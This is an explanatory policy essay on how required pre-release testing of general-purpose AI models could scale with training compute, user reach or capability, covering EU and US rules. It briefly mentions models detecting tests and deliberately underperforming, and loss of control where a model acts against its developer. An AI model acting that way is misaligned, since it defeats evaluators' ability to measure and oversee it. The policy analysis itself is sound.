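# Should required AI testing scale with training compute, deployment reach or capability?

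## What testing effort is and what it could scale with

Pre-release testing of an AI model is an attempt to find out what the model can do and how it is likely to go wrong. This section concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training on trillions of words of text. Nobody can tell from the parameters alone whether a model will help a stranger break into a hospital's network or make up the dose of a medicine, so people have to test it. Developers long decided for themselves how much testing to do, but governments have now begun to make it compulsory. The European Union's AI Act, for example, generally requires testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Once testing is compulsory, someone has to decide how much of it each model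 gets, and on what basis. The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train the model, the number of people who use it, and what it can do.

### Trigger and effort

A testing law has to set both a trigger, which is the condition that decides whether a model needs testing, and the testing effort, which is how much testing the model then gets. Debates often conflate the two. A law that required "adequate evaluation" of every model above a certain size, without defining "adequate", would have an exact trigger but no rule for effort.

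The distinction matters because a measure can be good for choosing which models to test but poor for setting how much testing they need. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using training compute as a trigger, but not as the final basis for deciding what safety measures a model needs. They argue that a crude proxy for risk should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome, definitive ones should wait for a better proxy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likewise treats compute as a filter for finding models that need a closer look. Even if compute picks out the right models, it doesn't follow that models trained with more compute should get more testing.

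Testing effort also has several components, including the number of trials, the computing budget, the hours of expert work, the duration, the repetition of tests after the model changes, and the independence of the testers. More trials help because models answer with some randomness. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in a thousand attempts has a 90 per cent chance of giving none in a hundred. A bigger computing budget lets the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Experts spend some of their hours on red-teaming, which means probing for a particular harm by any route they can think of, and some on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools or extra training. Slight changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the output, as Heim and Koessler point out, so a hurried tester can easily miss an ability the model has. They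 also suggest fresh capability tests at intervals, and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family.

Independence is harder to quantify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote to inform the state's lawmaking, lists three advantages that outside testers have over a developer's own staff and contractors: there are thousands of them, their backgrounds are more varied, and they lack commercial ties to the developer. An hour of testing by an independent evaluator, meaning one with no financial stake in the developer, can be worth more than an hour in-house, but a rule that counted only hours would treat the two as equal.

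A rule can link testing effort to any of these measures in three ways. A single threshold applies all the requirements to models above it and none to those below. Several tiers add requirements in stages. For example, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, an American proposal, would have required registration and benchmarks for lower-compute models, and a safety plan and a permit for higher-compute ones. A continuous scale uses a formula, such as adding a fixed number of expert hours each time the number of users doubles.

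Testing requirements usually increase in steps, although the California report concedes that most risks vary continuously. With steps, two nearly identical models on either side of a threshold get entirely different treatment, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to stop just short of it. A continuous scale removes this abrupt change but requires more accurate measurement. If estimates are wrong by 30 per cent, a continuous rule assigns the wrong amount of testing to every model, while a one-step rule does so only for models near the threshold.

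### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on a number with a decimal point. For the language models that these laws mostly concern, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain this figure in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, in effect a multiplication and an addition. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

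Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because the company published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold. When Erben and colleagues included finer details, such as the extra computation that very long texts require, they got 4.06 × 10^25, which is about 6 per cent higher.

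Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, which is well under the European line, but mistakenly using all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25, well over it.

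A second way to estimate the same figure is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed they actually reached, usually between 20 and 60 per cent. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of top speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is a normal length for such a run. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that European guidelines accept estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error.

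People disagree more about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run, because later refinement typically added around 1 per cent to training compute in 2024. Yet they cite estimates that such refinement can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, but not abandoned experiments. Neither total includes the computation a model performs once it is in use.

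### Deployment reach

Deployment reach can mean the number of people or organisations that use a model, or the number of requests it answers. These counts can rank models differently, because a model with fewer users may answer more requests. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article without knowing that a model wrote it. If such readers counted, every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the measure would not distinguish between those models.

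Counting the users of a chatbot with accounts is fairly simple once the regulator has defined how many requests in what period make someone a user. It is harder to count people who use a model through another company's product. A company can rent access to a model through an API, which lets its software call the model, and build a product with two million users, while the model's provider may see only one customer. Counting requests instead can overstate the number of people, since one programmer running automated jobs can send more requests than thousands of casual users. Röttger and colleagues propose that each firm offering access to many users, above a threshold still to be set, report its own monthly numbers. The company with two million users would then report them itself, though this would cause some double counting.

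Reach is even harder to measure for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer may have no idea how many people use them. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts as a substitute because they show popularity rather than the number of monthly users. Their own scheme could still count people who use an open-weight model through hosted services, but not those who run a copy privately.

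### Capability

Capability is what a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, especially in areas where it could cause severe harm. Capability evaluations are tests meant to measure this. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, are the inexpensive kind. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* uses a statistical method that looks for the main patterns in results from many benchmarks and condenses them into a very small number of general scores. Such scores are useful for finding the most advanced models, but they will miss some dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one area and still do poorly on general benchmarks.

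What a model can do is also different from what it tends to do. A draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which Röttger and colleagues quote, calls these tendencies "propensities" and lists discriminatory bias as one example. A model may be able to write working malware but almost always refuse, while another may readily attempt it without being able to succeed.

Capabilities and propensities call for different tests. To establish a capability, testers try as hard as they can to elicit it. A few clear successes may be enough, while failure proves little because better elicitation might have succeeded. A propensity is a rate, so testers have to observe the model in realistic conditions, over enough trials to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, also from the Joint Research Centre, proposes a double trigger that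 combines capability with safety benchmarks. Most existing proposals for a capability trigger cover only capability.

### How harm depends on the number of users

Whether testing should grow with reach depends on which harms the tests are for. Harm from errors in ordinary use grows with the number of conversations. If a model gives seriously harmful advice once in 100,000 conversations, that comes to one case every ten days at 10,000 conversations a day, and a thousand cases a day at 100 million. Röttger and colleagues make this argument about bias, saying that a slant too slight to matter in one conversation could shift public opinion when millions of people encounter it. This could happen even if the model isn't especially capable. They judge such harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but almost certainly already happening.

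Deliberate misuse works differently, because one user can be enough. Say that one user in a million has both the will and the skill to do serious damage with a model. Among a thousand users, the chance that at least one such person is present is about 0.1 per cent. Among a million it is 63 per cent, and among ten million it is above 99.99 per cent. So reach matters at first and then almost stops mattering, at least for a harm that needs to happen only once. (Petty fraud is more like ordinary error, since each extra fraudster adds a little more.)

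A system with few users can also be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When set to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A testing rule based on user numbers would have given no reason to examine it.

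Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and people fail to stop it, can occur without outside users. A developer may use a new model on the company's own code and computers for months before release. Heim and Koessler therefore expect the number of users to be a poor indicator of this risk, and of the risk that thieves copy a model before launch. The relevant facts for both risks are what the model can do and what access it has inside the company.

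### When each measure becomes known, and four questions

The amount of testing required before release can depend only on what is known by then. Training compute is known first. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a rough idea of a model's size three to twelve months before training, a confident estimate of its compute in the last days or weeks beforehand, and the exact total after a run that typically takes two to six months. Capability can be measured during training but settles only afterwards. Reach is known only after release, although a company adding a model to a product with 50 million users can make a fair guess earlier.

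The order in which the measures become known limits what each can do. The California report observes that a regulator can hardly expect a developer to take care over training data if the developer learns only after release that the rule applies. If the rule depends on capability, someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. Heim and Koessler propose screening models by compute first, then evaluating the capability of those that remain. That works as long as the compute screen doesn't exclude dangerous models.

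Any testing rule can be judged by whether its measure tracks the harm in question, is known in time to act on, is cheap to establish and is hard to game. Heim and Koessler gave many possible measures a first-pass rating in 2024, and their ratings of training compute, deployment reach and capability correspond closely to these four criteria.

| Question | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Number of users |
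|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks harm? | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others |
| Known in time? | Before training | Before release, not before training | Sometimes before release, not before training |
| Easy to measure? | High | Medium | High |
| Hard to game? | High | Low to medium | High |

Some of these ratings now look too high. User numbers are rated "high" for ease of measurement, but business customers and open-weight models make users hard to count. Compute's "medium" rating for tracking harm also looks doubtful. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training-compute triggers miss powerful deployments whose capability comes from how people run the model rather than how the developer trained it.

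The rating for gaming depends on whether gaming includes misreporting. Heim and Koessler reason that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule ends up with a weaker model, whereas one who wants a low benchmark score can train for a low score and keep the underlying ability. This is a good argument about developers who change how much compute they use, but it doesn't address those who misreport it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent technical means of checking them or of discovering undeclared training runs. Self-reporting has failed before. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies judge for themselves whether they were covered, and the California report cites it as a warning that hardly anyone may comply with such a rule.

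## The European Union's rule: tests required above 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The legal test is therefore about capability, but in practice it depends mostly on compute, because *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The law calls models in this class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and requires their developers to evaluate them.

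A lower compute threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, for example, does not count. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models mostly have paperwork to do, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, while testing duties begin at 10^25 FLOP.

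### Notification and rebuttal

Under *Article 52*, also from the European Commission, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has to notify the Commission before the model exists. Otherwise, it has to keep counting compute even after release, because the Commission treats all the developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through further training.

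In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how they calculated it. Developers can work from the hardware or from the model's architecture, the two methods described in the previous section. Besides the pre-training run, they have to count fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, because Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, includes both. Heim and Koessler would count only the pre-training run.

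A company that modifies someone else's model can also count as its provider under the law. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, this applies particularly when the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute. A third of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so fine-tuning that model would have to use more compute than the entire European threshold to meet this condition. Apart from one small robotics model, the most compute Heim and Koessler had seen used for fine-tuning was about 14 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Very few modifiers would have qualified as providers on those figures, although modifications that use little compute can improve a model considerably.

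A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way. Safeguards don't count as a reason, so a model that could help someone make a weapon stays in the class even if its developer has trained it to refuse. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

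These exemptions depend on how a model compares with its rivals. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time and has declined to tie it to a fixed level of ability. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore be easier to exempt in 2026 than it would have been in 2024. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so an exemption is easier to argue for a model just above the threshold than for one at fifty times that level.

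### The case for starting with compute

The most important premise in Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds is that training compute correlates with risk. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which show that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls predictably as training compute grows. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue unintended aims. People are also likely to use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, which makes their failures more harmful.

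This premise links compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, and Heim and Koessler concede that all three links are imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. These weaknesses compound. For illustration, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). One can therefore accept scaling laws and still agree with Heim and Koessler that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

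Another premise is that developers know the compute figure early. This lets a regulator require precautions during training, such as stronger protection against theft. A rule based on test results would take effect too late for that.

Compute is also easy to calculate and is a single number, whereas capability has many dimensions and its benchmarks go out of date.

Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure. A company that rents out chips can see how much computation a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data. This premise is currently weaker than the others because a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check its figures.

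Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a compute threshold spares developers who can't afford much regulation. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff. But the computation a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money.

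Heim and Koessler therefore want compute used only as a first filter before evaluations. They compare it with the ecological risk assessments of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and look more closely only if it does. A regulator could still require a few precautions for every model above the compute threshold, provided developers could drop any that proved unnecessary.

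This is a good reason to examine models above the 10^25 threshold, but it does little to address dangerous models below it. The AI Act has a separate procedure for those.

### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class regardless of its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but either way it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. These criteria include training compute, deployment reach and capability.

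| Measure | What the Commission considers under Annex XIII | Figure in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, or estimated cost, time or energy; also parameters and the size or quality of the data | None |
| Capability | Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | None |
| Deployment reach | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 |
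| Deployment reach | Registered end-users | None |

The annex also covers the kinds of input and output a model handles, and gives biological sequences as an example. That could matter for a small model that designs proteins, if it were general enough to fall under these rules.

If a developer has made its model available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU, the law presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU's market because of its reach. This settles only one of the criteria that the Commission has to weigh, whereas crossing 10^25 FLOP puts the model in the class unless the developer wins an exemption. The wording also seems to count businesses that have access to the model, whether or not they use it, so a large cloud company might pass 10,000 on the first day by adding a small model to its catalogue. The law sets no figure for end-users, although another EU law,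 the Digital Services Act, sets one for online platforms (45 million monthly users).

It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51 allows designation for "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, which suggests it could. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under that definition, a mediocre model with 50 million users might pose no systemic risk, however many people it misled. A designation based mainly on user numbers could therefore be challenged, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question definitively.

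Designation is also likely to come late. Trinity Large, the mixture-of-experts model from the previous section, used well under 10^25 operations. If a model of that size proved unusually good at writing malware, the Commission could designate it, and the testing duties would apply once the Commission informed the developer. But somebody would have to discover the ability first, and most models have too few users before release to be designated on user numbers. The procedure can therefore make a developer test a model already in use, but it will seldom produce tests before release. If the model is open-weight, people may have downloaded copies before the duties apply, and no one can recall those copies.

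### What crossing the line requires

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, imposes four duties on developers of models in the systemic-risk class. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing such as red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the article doesn't specify how much testing is required. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's site, adds that developers should evaluate a model particularly before its first release, through internal or independent testing "as appropriate".

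The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, explains the rule in detail. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

A developer that signs the Code agrees to make a full assessment before release. This has to cover at least four risks:

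- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

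The Code requires testers to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to give it tools like those it will have in real use. They must also reduce the chance that the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request.

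The Code is much vaguer about quantity. Its closest thing to a figure for testing effort is "at least 20 business days", which it gives as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Testers need relevant expertise, typically shown by a PhD or three years' work in the field. They should have "adequate" staff and an "adequate" computing budget, with enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The Code doesn't set numbers for staff, computing budget or trials, so two developers could both allow 20 business days, one with three testers and the other with thirty.

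Both the developer's own staff and independent evaluators have to test the model. A developer can go without independent evaluators if it starts looking early and still finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It then has to treat their absence as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After releasing a model, developers monitor how people use it and reassess it if its abilities, tools or uses change materially. For their most capable models, they generally send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

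The Code relaxes several of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model. The new model must not introduce materially different ways for harm to occur. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher than the reference model's. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as in design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. A model that meets these conditions for a given risk doesn't need independent evaluation for that risk. If it meets them for every risk, it doesn't need the six-monthly reports either.

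This relief suits families of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. If Anthropic released all three together and showed that Opus, the largest, was safe, it could rely on much of that work for the smaller two, provided they had similar safeguards.

One condition looks too generous. A reference model must normally have passed a full assessment, but any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 also qualifies if its developer knows enough about it and nobody has good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer can therefore justify lighter testing by citing a model that never went through the assessment. This matters less as newer models surpass the older ones, because new models that score no higher than the older ones will tend to be small.

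### Whether effort grows beyond the line

Once a model is in the class, more training compute doesn't increase the testing required. The same duties apply at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as at 10^27. The Code does ask developers to run lighter tests at intervals, but they may set those intervals by training compute, dates, stages of development or the number of people with access.

Deployment reach has a small influence on the testing required. The Code lists the numbers of business users and end-users among the possible sources of risk, and it calls for a new assessment when the way people use a model changes materially. It does not specify how much testing a given number of users requires.

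Capability matters most in deciding how much testing a model needs. Developers have to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the current model hasn't reached. If the lighter tests give cause for concern, the developer has to investigate more broadly or deeply. Similar models get relief, so the developer's full effort goes into models that can do more than their predecessors. In effect, testing scales with how far a model's capabilities exceed those of models already on the market or already assessed.

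That is sensible for dangers such as weapons and hacking, where a developer usually learns little from testing a second model of equal ability. It is less suitable for errors in ordinary use. A new model may be no more capable than the last but reach a hundred times as many people, and the developer could still claim the relief unless it treated the wider use as a material increase in risk.

The Code also doesn't quantify how much testing each level of risk requires. Under the Code, scrutiny should be "proportionate" to the risk, and "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose. The developer first decides how much testing that means, then has to defend the decision to the AI Office. How much testing is adequate will therefore depend on how strictly the AI Office enforces the rules.

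The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million. Two days before the powers began, the Commission published details of a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can use the channel to report a developer they believe has broken the rules, including the testing duties. These companies may notice poor testing before the AI Office does, because they see how the model behaves in their own products. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected enforcement to tighten gradually, with the AI Office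 concentrating on some areas first.

### A fixed line and a growing number of models

The AI Office's workload depends on how many models exceed 10^25 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that number through 2028. They based the forecast on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, drawn from the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models.

They began with the total computation available for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year and another at 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, which produced annual growth of about 4.1-fold. At that rate the total would grow almost 300-fold in four years. They then assumed that training runs for released models would use 40 per cent of this computation in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, running models for users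 and other work.

Last, Kumar and Manning divided the training computation among models of different sizes. In past years, models in one size range had together received roughly ten times as much computation as models a tenth their size. The simulations used ratios from 8 to 12.6. Kumar and Manning also varied the largest model's share of each year's training computation, from 5 to 50 per cent. They then drew models at random in each size range until they had used up that range's share.

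| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period. The number stays steady because of how companies divide their computation. If they devote about ten times as much in total to models ten times as large, each tenfold range of sizes contains a similar number of models. The moving threshold always covers one such range, while a fixed threshold covers more of them as the largest models grow.

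These numbers are a rough guide to the Commission's caseload. The forecast leaves out some less prominent models that are missing from the database, as well as companies that become providers by modifying a model. But it includes models that developers may never offer in Europe and image or video models that may not be general-purpose. Even so, a fivefold increase in models above the line would strain the supply of qualified evaluators, unless many of the new models obtained exemptions or the relief for similar models.

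The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act. Article 51 lets it do so, and add benchmarks alongside compute, through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers the Act grants. Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. The EU amended parts of the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

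There are reasons both to lower and to raise the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. It might need to rise if experience shows that models just above it pose little danger, and because cheaper chips will bring smaller developers under the rule. A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the number of newly covered models manageable. But it would stop covering new models at an older level of capability, even if that level was still dangerous.

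## American laws and bills that combine compute with company size

American lawmakers usually set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure, and add a condition about company size. Most duties then apply only to developers that have trained a very large model and also earned or spent a lot of money. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and a bill in Congress would make oversight stricter as companies grow.

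### From the 2023 order to three state laws

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government and share their red-teaming results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most state bills still use its main threshold as their reference point, however, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of nine sets of rules and proposals.

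California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. Based on Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet both conditions at 2024 prices. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted larger and larger models. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a rule covering only the most expensive models could "give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

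A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers and covers small models no better. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers that meet only the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds.

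| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Assessment of catastrophic risks | Required | Required | Required |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required yearly from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

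None of these laws sets how much testing a model gets. The developer writes and publishes a framework explaining how it will look for catastrophic risks, and then has to follow it. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore promise and carry out very different amounts of testing.

Requirements for outside evaluation have been the hardest part to pass. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included one, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, while Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluation.

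It is unclear how many models these laws cover. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI that found three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, and infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. The count is probably too low, because Kumar and Manning put the number of models above 10^25 at about 30 a year earlier, and outsiders can count only models whose compute they can estimate. Developers know their own totals, but the public has no simple way to check which of them must comply.

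### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply similar rules nationally and add a licensed outside verifier for the biggest companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft closely followed the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

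The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The bill divides these developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and each tier also has the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
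|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed verifier assess safety continuously |

A developer moves up a tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. Both cover three years, so the middle tier starts at an average of about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in spending. That revenue threshold is about a thirtieth of the one in the state laws, so the spending threshold will determine the tier for most companies.

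In the lowest tier, the bill requires disclosure but hardly any testing. The report on a new model must include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework. But only large developers need a framework, so a smaller one may have no assessments to report.

A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has a catastrophic capability and how it uses the results in deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. It also has to cover its use of outside assessors. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and update them as needed. Every year, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company that promised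 a week of testing and did it would pass, provided a week met the federal minimum.

For very large developers, the licensed verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, an unsupervised attack or serious crime, or a loss of control.

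This definition leaves out errors in ordinary use. A chatbot that gave harmful medical advice to a thousand people a day in separate conversations would not cause any single incident large enough to count. Wider use could make the standard easier to meet, because the benefits keep growing with the number of users while the risk of a one-off catastrophe levels off.

Company size determines who gets a verifier, but the verifier decides how often to report, based on the "nature, severity, and evolution" of the catastrophic risks. It must report at least every six months. If a company's new model could plan cyberattacks that its predecessor could not, the verifier could move to monthly reports. It would also have to send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that its earlier approval no longer held. The Department of Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for example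 to check a finding by repeating the work.

Even frequent reports can be based on little testing, because the bill doesn't specify a number of trials or expert hours. To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and the department must find the plan adequate. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That gives verifiers a good reason to test thoroughly, but the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

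A very large developer has 14 days to answer a report with the corrective steps it has taken or plans to take. The verifier then has 7 days to give its opinion on whether those steps are enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by renewable orders of up to 90 days. These powers also cover models that a company uses only internally, and they are considerably stronger than anything in SB 53.

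### Thresholds that can only rise

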